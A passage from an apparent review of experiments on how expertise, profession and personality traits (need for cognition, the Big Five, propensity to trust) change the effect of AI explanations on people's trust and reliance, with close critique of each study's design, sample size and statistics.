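When a language model writes the explanation, the reader's knowledge of the particular problem may matter more than general background. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a question but would usually be unable to solve it, and divided them into five arms of 25. Each participant judged whether eight AI answers were correct, and four of them were.

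One group saw only the answer. A second saw the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an explanation written afterwards that argued for the answer, and the fifth saw one that gave arguments for and against it. Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time or could not solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of AI answers that they judged correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

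| | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Every kind of explanation was associated with better judgements than the answer alone among people who did not know the solution, and with worse judgements among those who said they knew it. This is the pattern we would expect if prior knowledge moderated the effect of explanations, and it fits the idea that explanations help most when people can't check an answer without them.

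However, Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for this split, and some of the groups must be small. The figure of 63.6% could come from as few as 11 judgements, 7 of them correct. The procedure also differed between the columns, because people who said they knew the solution had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, while everyone else went straight to the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first could change how much attention people pay to an explanation, so the difference may come partly from the order of steps.

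The overall results are also more favourable to explanations than the paper's own account of them. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased it. In their data, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other arms. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong ones almost stayed the same, going from 54.2% to 54.0%. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of correct ones by about 14. Only arguments both for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, to 46.9%.

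Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who knew their subject much better. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 trivia players who had competed for 3.2 years on average. The players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores before giving its final answer.

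The teams did better with AI than people or AI alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. But when one of the two AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues found that highly skilled teams were especially prone to this, which they attribute to overconfidence in first judgements. Expertise may therefore protect people from bad advice but also make it harder for them to accept good advice that contradicts them.

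Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The explanations may not have caused this, since the systems' builders designed them and the better systems may also have cited more clues. Coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI answer was right, but players tended to trust surface features such as quotations. The tournaments had no novices and no rounds with AI suggestions but no explanations, so they can't show whether experts use explanations differently from other people.

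### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide who is knowledgeable. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they reflect confidence as well as knowledge. Nourani and colleagues grouped people by their coursework instead, because novices may overrate themselves and experts may underrate themselves. If confident people both rate themselves highly and resist advice, researchers who use self-ratings will mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of expertise.

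Even random mistakes in sorting people into novices and experts make it harder to detect that expertise changes an explanation's effect. Suppose an explanation raises over-reliance by 10 points among novices and not at all among experts, but a fifth of each group belongs in the other. The group labelled novices will show a rise of 8 points and the group labelled experts a rise of 2. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 6, and a study would need nearly three times as many participants to detect it as reliably.

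A test avoids the problem of confidence, but it may not measure the knowledge the task requires. The students in the robot study had passed a test on AI concepts, but hardly any of them recognised the Q-values. For a study of Emily's loan application, the most useful test would probably be to have participants judge similar applications without AI.

Studies also use "expert" and "novice" for very different people. The experts on insects needed only a year of university courses, while the non-experts on the exam questions were high-school graduates who had studied all three subjects. If people with intermediate knowledge gain the most, as the trainee did on ordinary loans in the earlier example, two studies that separate experts from novices at different levels can reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the people they tested.

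Finally, the studies measure different outcomes, so the same reaction can count as a success in one and a failure in another. The insect experts sensibly distrusted a system that was wrong more than half the time, but their distrust would have counted as a failure in a study that aimed to raise trust. Truss and colleagues treat a rise in reported trust as a benefit, and their participants made no decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. If the predictions in their charts had been wrong, the same rise in trust would have been a warning sign of the kind Palod and colleagues designed their study to detect.

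## Experiments with clinicians

Many of the experiments on working professionals come from medicine, where differences between clinicians, such as specialism and years in practice, are easy to record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, counted 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Average performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

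### Arrows on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all working in the United States or Canada. The second group, the "non-task experts" of the title, often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. They still know far more than lay participants.

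Each doctor reviewed eight patients online. For each patient, they saw a short history, an X-ray, and advice that listed findings and proposed a diagnosis. On a random half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told about half the doctors that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist had prepared all the advice and arrows. The analysis covers six patients because one X-ray was normal, with nothing for arrows to point at, and a technical fault left another without arrows.

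This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, since doctors got the same kind of advice with and without arrows. However, because all of the advice was correct, the experiment can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted all of it without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%.

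| Effect of adding arrows | Internal and emergency doctors | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.66 points (p = 0.042) | +3.41 points (p = 0.120) |
| Rated quality of advice, from 1 to 7 | +0.24 (p = 0.011) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) |

Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-specialists benefited considerably, while the effect on radiologists was not significant. In their statistical model, they tested whether the arrows' effect depended on the supposed source of the advice, but not whether it depended on specialism, so these results do not show that the arrows helped one group more than the other. A rough calculation from the two p-values gives a difference between the groups of 2.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +9, so the non-specialists may have gained more than the radiologists, about the same, or less.

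The difference between the groups also depends on the scale used to measure it. The published averages imply that arrows raised accuracy from roughly 79% to 85% among the non-specialists and from roughly 90% to 93% among the radiologists, so the non-specialists gained more in percentage points. But the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups.

The radiologists had little room to improve. Arrows seemed to help them much more on the hardest case than on the others. This resembles the earlier loan example, in which an explanation changed the experienced officer's behaviour only on the complicated loan, but the evidence comes from a single X-ray. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may not need arrows when they already know from the written findings where to look.

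In the main model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30, but this figure is for advice labelled as human. For advice labelled as AI, the multiplier calculated from the model's figures is about 1.3. The difference between the labels was not significant and may be due to chance. Still, the study's evidence that arrows help is weaker for advice labelled as AI, which is the kind that matters here.

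In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, Gaube and colleagues included wrong advice, which doctors often failed to reject. The newer experiment doesn't show how arrows would have affected this. Arrows might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, or they might expose it by pointing to healthy tissue, much as the highlighted path in the maze experiments ran through a wall. Radiologists would be more likely than non-specialists to notice, so they might gain more from arrows when the advice is wrong.

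### Estimating the age of a fetus in three stages

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the United Kingdom to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians went through the images alone, then with an AI model's estimates, and then with explanations added, waiting at least a day between rounds. Each explanation matched parts of the image to parts of scans in the model's training data.

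The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days with both estimates and explanations. The estimates significantly reduced the error, but the further fall of 1.4 days was not significant. Because the model's estimates were the same in the last two stages, comparing those stages isolates the effect of the explanations.

The design does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order of the stages. By the third stage, the clinicians had seen the images twice and had already worked with the model. Practice could have improved their estimates, or boredom could have made them worse, and either change would look like an effect of the explanations. To measure the effect of order, the researchers would have needed a second group that repeated the stage with the model's estimates but no explanations.

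The average also hides large differences between clinicians. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose by 0.4 to 4.6 days. One of those who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician had not revealed the model's predictions because, they wrote, the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions.

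Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not significantly predict which clinicians would benefit from explanations. The only significant predictors were the clinicians' opinions of the explanations after the last stage. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between agreement that they helped and the change in error). A hospital can't use these ratings to decide in advance who should get explanations, because clinicians give them only after using the explanations.

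With ten participants, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach significance, so experience could matter a good deal without the study detecting it. Some of the variation between clinicians must also be chance, because a person's average error would change a little if they repeated the task under identical conditions. The study had no repeated stage to measure that change. Nicolson and colleagues do cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who found that clinicians also varied widely in how they responded to AI predictions without explanations, and that years of experience did not clearly predict who benefited.

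The participants were specialists in ultrasound, but they had not been trained for this task. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and compare the result with a growth chart, whereas here they had to judge its age by eye. None of them had used heatmaps (coloured overlays that mark the areas a model relied on) to analyse images before. Some said the explanations were confusing or had little to do with the scan in front of them. The sonographers' knowledge could therefore have made the explanations harder to accept, because the model compared images in a way they would not.

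### Prescribing in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) avoided the fixed order in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor set an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After four practice cases, each doctor worked through 12 cases drawn from a set of 24.

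The experiment had four arms, and every doctor took part in all of them with different patients. In one arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In each of the other three, they also saw either what other doctors had prescribed to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation. Since different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, the researchers could compare doses for that patient with and without the explanation. They also varied the order of the cases to balance out any practice effects.

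The AI's suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without help, and by 85 ml an hour when the suggestions came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. The advice clearly influenced the doctors, but explaining it did not increase its influence. Doctors spent about as long on each case with an explanation (83 seconds) as without one (79 seconds), so they may not have studied the explanations closely.

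The explanation may have been poor, and a better one might have had more influence. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the average for the patient's group. From this, a doctor can see why the system put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suits the group. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem medically plausible.

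It is also unclear whether more influence would have been good. Experts disagree about the right doses for sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far the doctors' doses shifted but not whether their decisions improved. When the right dose is disputed, a useful explanation can give a doctor grounds for rejecting the recommended one, so it isn't surprising that doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

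Studies in which the AI's advice was known to be wrong give little reason to expect explanations to protect clinicians from such advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment on antidepressant prescribing in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

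### A lung-cancer tool without an advice-only arm

The study that found the largest improvement cannot show what the explanations contributed. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that predicts how patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other oncologists, some still in training, each assessed ten patients. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each of the 100 patients, giving 200 assessments.

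The doctors had to predict whether treatment would at least stop the cancer from progressing. They assessed each patient first with the clinical data and any available images, then again with the model's prediction and SHAP charts. Their sensitivity, the share of patients with a good response whom they correctly identified, rose from 0.72 to 0.87 overall, from 0.68 to 0.83 among specialists, and from 0.77 to 0.90 among non-specialists.

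No doctor saw predictions without charts, so the improvement could come from the predictions, the charts or simply a second look at the patient.

The improvement is less impressive than the sensitivity figures suggest. Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but a doctor who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time, with a sensitivity of 1, because treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients. The published figures imply that doctors correctly identified about 29% of non-responders before using the tool and about 24% afterwards. The tool seems to have made doctors more optimistic, and the extra optimism was right more often than wrong because most patients responded.

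Specialists followed wrong suggestions more often than non-specialists did (72.2% versus 63.6%). One would expect the opposite if expertise protected people from bad advice. However, these percentages could come from as few as 18 and 11 assessments, respectively, and Prelaj and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

A clearer change was that the two groups agreed more with each other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both groups had seen the same predictions, so both may simply have moved towards the AI. When a specialist and a non-specialist at a hospital use the same tool, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

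### Specialism, seniority and profession

A doctor's specialty predicts performance better than it predicts how an explanation affects them. In the X-ray study, radiologists were more accurate overall than the other doctors, but the study did not show that they gained less from arrows. In the lung-cancer study, the two groups did not differ significantly before or after using the tool.

Specialism may also affect which explanations clinicians prefer. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to assess ten COVID-19 patients each. An AI system had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. For every patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities). The infectious-disease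 specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their assessments. The emergency doctors preferred SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said in an interview that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine.

Clinicians may prefer an explanation without using it well. Bergomi and colleagues chose the patients so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. All the correct predictions came first, which may have built trust before the errors began. Predictions also counted as wrong if they differed from the hospital's decisions during the pandemic, and some of these patients may have been borderline. Since every clinician saw explanations for every patient, the study can't show whether explanations caused the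 high agreement.

The evidence doesn't show that senior clinicians are harder to persuade. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, agreement with the AI tended to rise with years of experience, especially among the infectious-disease specialists, but each specialty had only five people, so one unusual doctor could produce such a trend. Nagendran and colleagues studied many more doctors, 31 of them consultants, and found practically no relationship between experience and how closely doctors followed the AI's fluid doses. For vasopressors, more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the AI's suggestions (r = −0.086 between experience and distance from the suggested dose, p = 0.047). Experience explains less than 1% of the variation, and the p-value is probably too low. With 86 independent observations, a correlation this small would give a p-value of about 0.43, so the analysis seems to have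 treated each doctor's several decisions as if they came from different people.

These results concern how far senior doctors follow AI advice in general, so they do not show whether an explanation changes a consultant's decisions more or less than a trainee's.

Differences between professions could arise from the work people do as well as from what they know. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. Participants reviewed five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate, and saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an if-then rule for each, in random order. Before and after the reviews, they rated the importance of explanations on a scale from −2 to +2. Physicians' average rating rose from 1.50 to 1.89 (p = 0.017), while nurses'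 stayed at 1.0.

Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use explanations to diagnose patients and plan treatment, while nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation won't change. This is plausible, but they did not report a test of whether the change in ratings differed between the two professions. Most of the nurses worked in Wisconsin and most of the physicians in Chicago, so some of the difference may also come from the workplace. Profession did not significantly predict how much the explanations increased reported trust or understanding.

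The participants also ranked the five measurements that best indicated a patient's risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 positions after a feature attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Profession did not significantly predict these changes either. The changes show that explanations affected what clinicians paid attention to. The study did not measure reliance or accuracy, because nobody had to decide whether to act on the model's warning and no group saw the warnings without explanations.

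Ratings like these can make explanations look more effective than they are. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. This association does not show that clinicians made better decisions. Trust and confidence also don't always rise together. In the fetal-age study, clinicians' confidence in their estimates rose slightly when explanations were added, but their trust in the model did not.

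### Small samples and simulated patients

Clinicians have little spare time, so most of these studies are too small to show whether explanations affect some groups more than others. Gaube and colleagues wanted 128 doctors in each group and fell short in both. A rough calculation from their results suggests that if the true difference between radiologists and other doctors were 2.25 points, a study with the same number of X-rays per doctor would need more than 4,000 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of five points would still take nearly 900 doctors. More X-rays per doctor would reduce these numbers, but Gaube and colleagues used only eight because they feared that a longer experiment would put doctors off.

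Small studies, such as the one by Nicolson and colleagues, are better suited to finding out how individual clinicians react. To tell lasting differences between clinicians from chance, researchers could have each clinician assess many cases with and without explanations, in random order, and repeat the exercise some weeks later. If the same clinicians benefited both times, a hospital would have a reason to offer explanations only to some staff.

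The cases also limit what the results can show. The X-ray readers knew that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment, and the intensive-care doctors could not see how a patient responded to a dose before choosing the next one. In a hospital, a doctor may be more careful because a patient could be harmed, or less careful because other patients are waiting. Some studies also used an unrealistic proportion of wrong advice. The AI was never wrong in the X-ray study, which makes agreeing with it look safe, and it was wrong half the time in the COVID-19 study, far more often than any hospital should accept.

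Finally, these experiments record people's first reactions to an unfamiliar tool. A sonographer who finds heatmaps confusing in the first week may later learn to read or ignore them. Nicolson and colleagues point out that clinicians might use such a tool for months or years, and recommend longer studies with repeated use and training.

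## Experiments that measure personality and thinking style

A personality questionnaire takes only a few minutes, so researchers can easily add one to an online experiment. Some who have done so report that explanations affect people differently. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati and colleagues, 2021) found that personality traits affected how students interacted with explanations in an intelligent tutoring system, software that adapts its teaching to each student. The explanations helped students see why the system showed them particular material, but the students did not have to decide, as a loan officer does, whether to follow advice that might be wrong.

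### Need for cognition

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people change a meal's ingredients, for example to make it low in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some designs only showed an explanation. Others used "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to make people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them decide first. According to Cau and Spano, people with a high need for cognition generally did better at the task, although they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than simple explanations. People with a low need for cognition found the task more demanding and the system more complex.

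Unsurprisingly, people who enjoy thinking do better at a task that requires it. This effect is b2 in the earlier equation, not the moderation, b3.

Other studies that Cau and Spano review suggest that need for cognition matters most when using an explanation takes effort. In a 2019 experiment by Millecamp and colleagues, participants made music playlists and had to open the explanations themselves. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and people with a high need for cognition less confident. In a 2020 follow-up, the explanations were always on screen, and need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people explanations without any recommendation, so there was no answer to copy, and people with a high need for cognition learned more. The pattern is plausible, but these studies measured confidence,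 perceptions and learning rather than reliance.

Cau and Spano's own loan experiment kept the explanations on screen next to the advice. They measured need for cognition with six questions and split the participants at the median. Both halves ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had expected the lower half to go by the AI's prediction and mostly ignore the explanation. The rankings are self-reported, and participants may have found it more flattering to say they had read the reasons than to admit copying the answer.

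The two halves did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the loans. The estimated difference in accuracy is close to zero, but if people in the lower half were right about 60% of loans, the results would be compatible with anything from about 56% to 65% in the upper half. Dividing people at the median also treats someone just above it the same as someone at the top. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, this loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants.

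Cau and Spano suggest that differences in need for cognition may fade as tasks get harder. Their results also fit the idea that these differences appear only when people have to make an effort to get the explanation. The experiment varied neither task difficulty nor the effort of opening an explanation, so it can't show which is right. It also compared the two halves' overall accuracy, and did not test whether adding an explanation to the same advice changed their accuracy by different amounts.

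### Two broad tests of personality

Two larger projects measured many characteristics at once. Both used psychology's standard description of personality, the Big Five traits of openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (readiness to cooperate and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency towards stress and unstable emotions).

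In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues gave 149 people from Prolific 20 minutes to review online comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The screen highlighted the ten words that most affected each label and showed their weights. The weights came from LIME, a feature attribution method that makes small changes to the input and records how the prediction changes. In one comment, an insult had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.030. Participants could correct the labels and the weights.

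Before the task, participants took a ten-question personality test, with two questions for each of five traits. The researchers then looked for links between eight characteristics (the five traits, age, gender and experience with AI) and four outcomes: engagement in finding the AI's mistakes, trust, how well people thought they understood the system, and how well they answered questions about it.

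Nimmo and colleagues found few effects. Older people scored lower on the questions, by about 0.6 marks out of 15 for every ten years of age. People with higher openness also scored lower, which is surprising because openness includes curiosity. The researchers suspect that their short test did not measure openness properly. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and warn that personalising explanations could be a "rabbit hole".

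Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it could not test whether a trait changes the effect of explanations. In the earlier equation, E is 1 for everybody, so the difference between people with and without a trait is b2 + b3, and the two terms can cancel. Suppose that curious people would score 10 points higher than others on understanding a system without an explanation, and that the explanation raises the others' scores by 10 points more than it raises curious people's. If everyone saw the explanation, the two groups would score the same, and a researcher would find no effect of curiosity even though the explanation had removed a 10-point difference.

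Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, checked these results with better measures. They replaced the ten-question personality test with a 44-question one, and tested people's knowledge of AI instead of relying only on self-ratings. Of 252 Americans who took the first survey, 149 scored at least 50% on the AI test and completed the experiment, coincidentally the same number as in the earlier study.

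Participants used a table of personal details to judge whether each of eight people from the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight cases again with an AI's prediction and a SHAP chart. The AI's overall accuracy was 88%, but the researchers chose eight cases where its predictions were uncertain, and it was wrong on four of them. Participants changed 34% of their answers on average.

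Khadar and colleagues first used linear models, which assume that each extra point on a trait has the same effect. When they tested demographics, experience and personality separately, none had a clearly significant effect. In models that combined several kinds of characteristic, people who knew more about AI had slightly more confidence in its predictions, but no personality trait had a clear effect.

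This design is an improvement because it measures how each person's answers changed, but the first round had no AI, so the change combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the chart. A conscientious person might be less swayed by advice but study the chart more closely, and these effects could offset each other. Khadar and colleagues left out an advice-only round partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require explanations, which makes unexplained advice less relevant in practice. They would still need that round to measure what the chart adds.

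### The curved relationships

Khadar and colleagues then tried models that allow curved relationships, and found several significant results. As conscientiousness rose, the change in people's confidence rose sharply, dipped and rose slightly again. People who did better on the AI test made fewer reliance errors (over-reliance and under-reliance counted together). In models that also allowed characteristics to interact, neuroticism and hours of AI experience in combination predicted how trust changed.

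These findings may be real, but there is good reason to wait for a replication. The researchers measured 12 characteristics and five outcomes, which makes 60 possible relationships, not counting combinations of characteristics. If none of these relationships existed, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The models that fitted a curve to each characteristic separately produced three significant results, about as many as expected by chance. However, two of them had p-values below 0.01, which chance produces less often, so it would be wrong to dismiss all three.

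Flexible curves can also fit random noise in the data. The combined model for trust explained 39.9% of the variation in the sample, but only 26% after adjustment for the model's complexity, and the figure could easily be lower still in a new sample. The link between AI knowledge and reliance errors was a straight line even in the flexible model, yet it did not appear in the earlier linear models, so the result seems to depend on technical choices about the analysis.

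Khadar and colleagues interpreted their results after seeing them. They find the result for neuroticism intuitive because a neurotic person might doubt AI in general or doubt their own knowledge, and these doubts would change trust in opposite directions. Because this explanation fits a change in either direction, finding one of them gives it little support. A proper replication would specify one curve in advance, for example that people of middling conscientiousness gain the most confidence, and test only for that curve in new participants.

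### How many people a study needs

Both projects found little in their linear models, but studies this small would miss most effects of a plausible size.

Suppose that an outcome has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) of 1, and that half of N participants get an explanation with their advice while the rest get the advice alone. The estimated effect of the explanation is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

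√(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N

To have an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For an effect of 0.4:

N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.4)² = 14² = 196

Now suppose that the explanation has an effect of 0.5 on people with a high need for cognition and 0.3 on people with a low one. The average effect is still 0.4, and the moderation is the difference of 0.2. To estimate it, researchers have to compare four groups of N/4 people each, and the chance errors in all four add up:

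√(4 × 4/N) = 4/√N

N = (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² = 56² = 3,136

The study needs 16 times as many people because the standard error is twice as large and the effect is half as large, and each of these multiplies the number by four. Even if the explanation worked three times as well for one group as for the other (0.6 against 0.2), the study would need 784 people.

Nimmo and colleagues and Khadar and colleagues looked for something easier to find, a plain correlation between a trait and an outcome. Here is the chance that a study of 149 people would detect a correlation of a given size:

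| True correlation | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% |
| 0.15 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 69% |
| 0.23 | 81% |
| 0.30 | 96% |

Nimmo and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 117 people, and they recruited 149. Their figures fit a test of whether all eight characteristics together account for a substantial share of the variation in an outcome, about 13% with 149 people. Such a test could easily miss a single trait with a modest effect, and a correlation of 0.15 would be missed more often than found.

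Poor measurement makes observed correlations smaller than the true ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that noise makes up half the variation in a two-question trait score and a fifth of the variation in the outcome. A true correlation of 0.30 would then be observed as about 0.19. A longer personality test reduces the noise in the trait score but not in the outcome.

Khadar and colleagues' measure of reliance seems to have been mostly noise. Participants made reliance errors on an average of 22% of the eight cases, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If every participant had exactly the same 22% chance of an error on each case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points:

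√(0.22 × 0.78 / 8) = 0.146

The scores therefore varied no more than they would have if all 149 people were identical. This calculation is rough, because luck produces less variation when some cases are harder than others, so real differences between people could still exist. But no personality test can predict a score that hardly distinguishes one person from another. If each person had judged 100 cases instead of eight, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points. For the share of answers that people changed, the standard deviation was 21 points and luck would produce about 17, so lasting differences between people could explain more of the variation.

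Nimmo and colleagues may also have mislabelled emotional stability scores as neuroticism. The short personality test they used is designed to score emotional stability, which is the opposite trait. In their data, people with higher neuroticism scores were more conscientious (r = 0.394), whereas psychologists would expect them to be less conscientious, as they were in Khadar and colleagues' data (r = −0.484). If so, Nimmo and colleagues' null results would stand, but anyone who pooled the two studies would combine opposite scales.

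### Trusting people

Propensity to trust may moderate the effect of explanations, since explanations are often meant to increase trust. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) describes a virtual reality experiment in which 40 people used a public transport assistant that planned their trips and handled requests for connections. Only some of them received explanations. People with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the assistant, and so did people who received explanations. Explanations did not significantly increase the trust participants showed in their behaviour.

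Disposition (b2) and the explanation (b1) both affected stated trust, but neither result is evidence of moderation. A study this small had little chance of detecting any. By the formula above, with 40 people divided into trusting and sceptical halves, the explanation's effect would have to differ between the halves by nearly 1.8 standard deviations for the study to be likely to detect the difference.

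Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues (2022) had a better opportunity to test for moderation in *Inhibitors and Enablers to Explainable AI Success* but did not take it. They analysed data from 90 people, mostly students, who played a version of the television game *Deal or No Deal*. Each player owns a sealed suitcase containing between $1 and $1,000,000. As players open other suitcases, they learn which amounts are left, and a bank repeatedly offers to buy theirs. A software agent advised them to accept or reject each offer and gave no explanation, a simple one or a complex one.

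Wienrich and colleagues found that the complex explanation increased trust but did not significantly change how often people rejected the advice. They had measured propensity to trust and need for cognition beforehand, but dropped both because, in a first look at the data, neither seemed to have much influence on the outcomes. They therefore never tested whether either trait changed the effect of the explanation.

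This is a risky way to choose moderators. An explanation might make sceptical people more trusting by reassuring them, and trusting people more doubtful by helping them notice flaws. The two groups could then have much the same average trust across the whole experiment, so the disposition would at first seem not to matter, even though the explanation had opposite effects on them.

Wienrich and colleagues found few interactions between the explanation and the participant characteristics they kept, including age, gender and confidence in one's own statistical knowledge. The strongest predictor of trust was how much intelligence participants attributed to the agent. But participants rated the agent's intelligence after the game, so a good experience with it may have led them to rate it as both intelligent and trustworthy. Because the system itself may change this rating, it is a poor basis for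 deciding in advance who should get which explanation.

A more recent experiment suggests that a more trusting disposition can go with less reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants first decided after reading an expert assessment. They decided again after talking to a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it the second time.

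Agreeable people reported more trust in the chatbot but were less likely to side with it (p = 0.032). Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were sticking with the experts' view. That fits the trait, since agreeing with the chatbot in this scenario meant disagreeing with the experts. In a task with no experts to defer to, the same people might well follow the AI more. Conscientious people also reported more trust, but conscientiousness did not predict their decisions. No trait predicted how much confidence people lost in the experts.

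The researchers adjusted their main results for personality but did not test whether it changed the effect of what the chatbot said. The fictional budget also had no correct answer, so switching to the chatbot's side was neither over-reliance nor appropriate reliance. The result is a reason to be wary of using trust questionnaires to predict who will follow an AI, but it provides little evidence about explanations.

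### Risk aversion

Researchers in this area have studied risk aversion less than the Big Five or need for cognition. Anderson, Burnett and colleagues treat attitudes to risk as a problem-solving style, one of the ways people differ when they use unfamiliar software. The experiments by Nimmo, Khadar, Wienrich, Yazan and their colleagues did not measure risk aversion, so they did not test the earlier prediction that it makes some people rely on AI more and others less.

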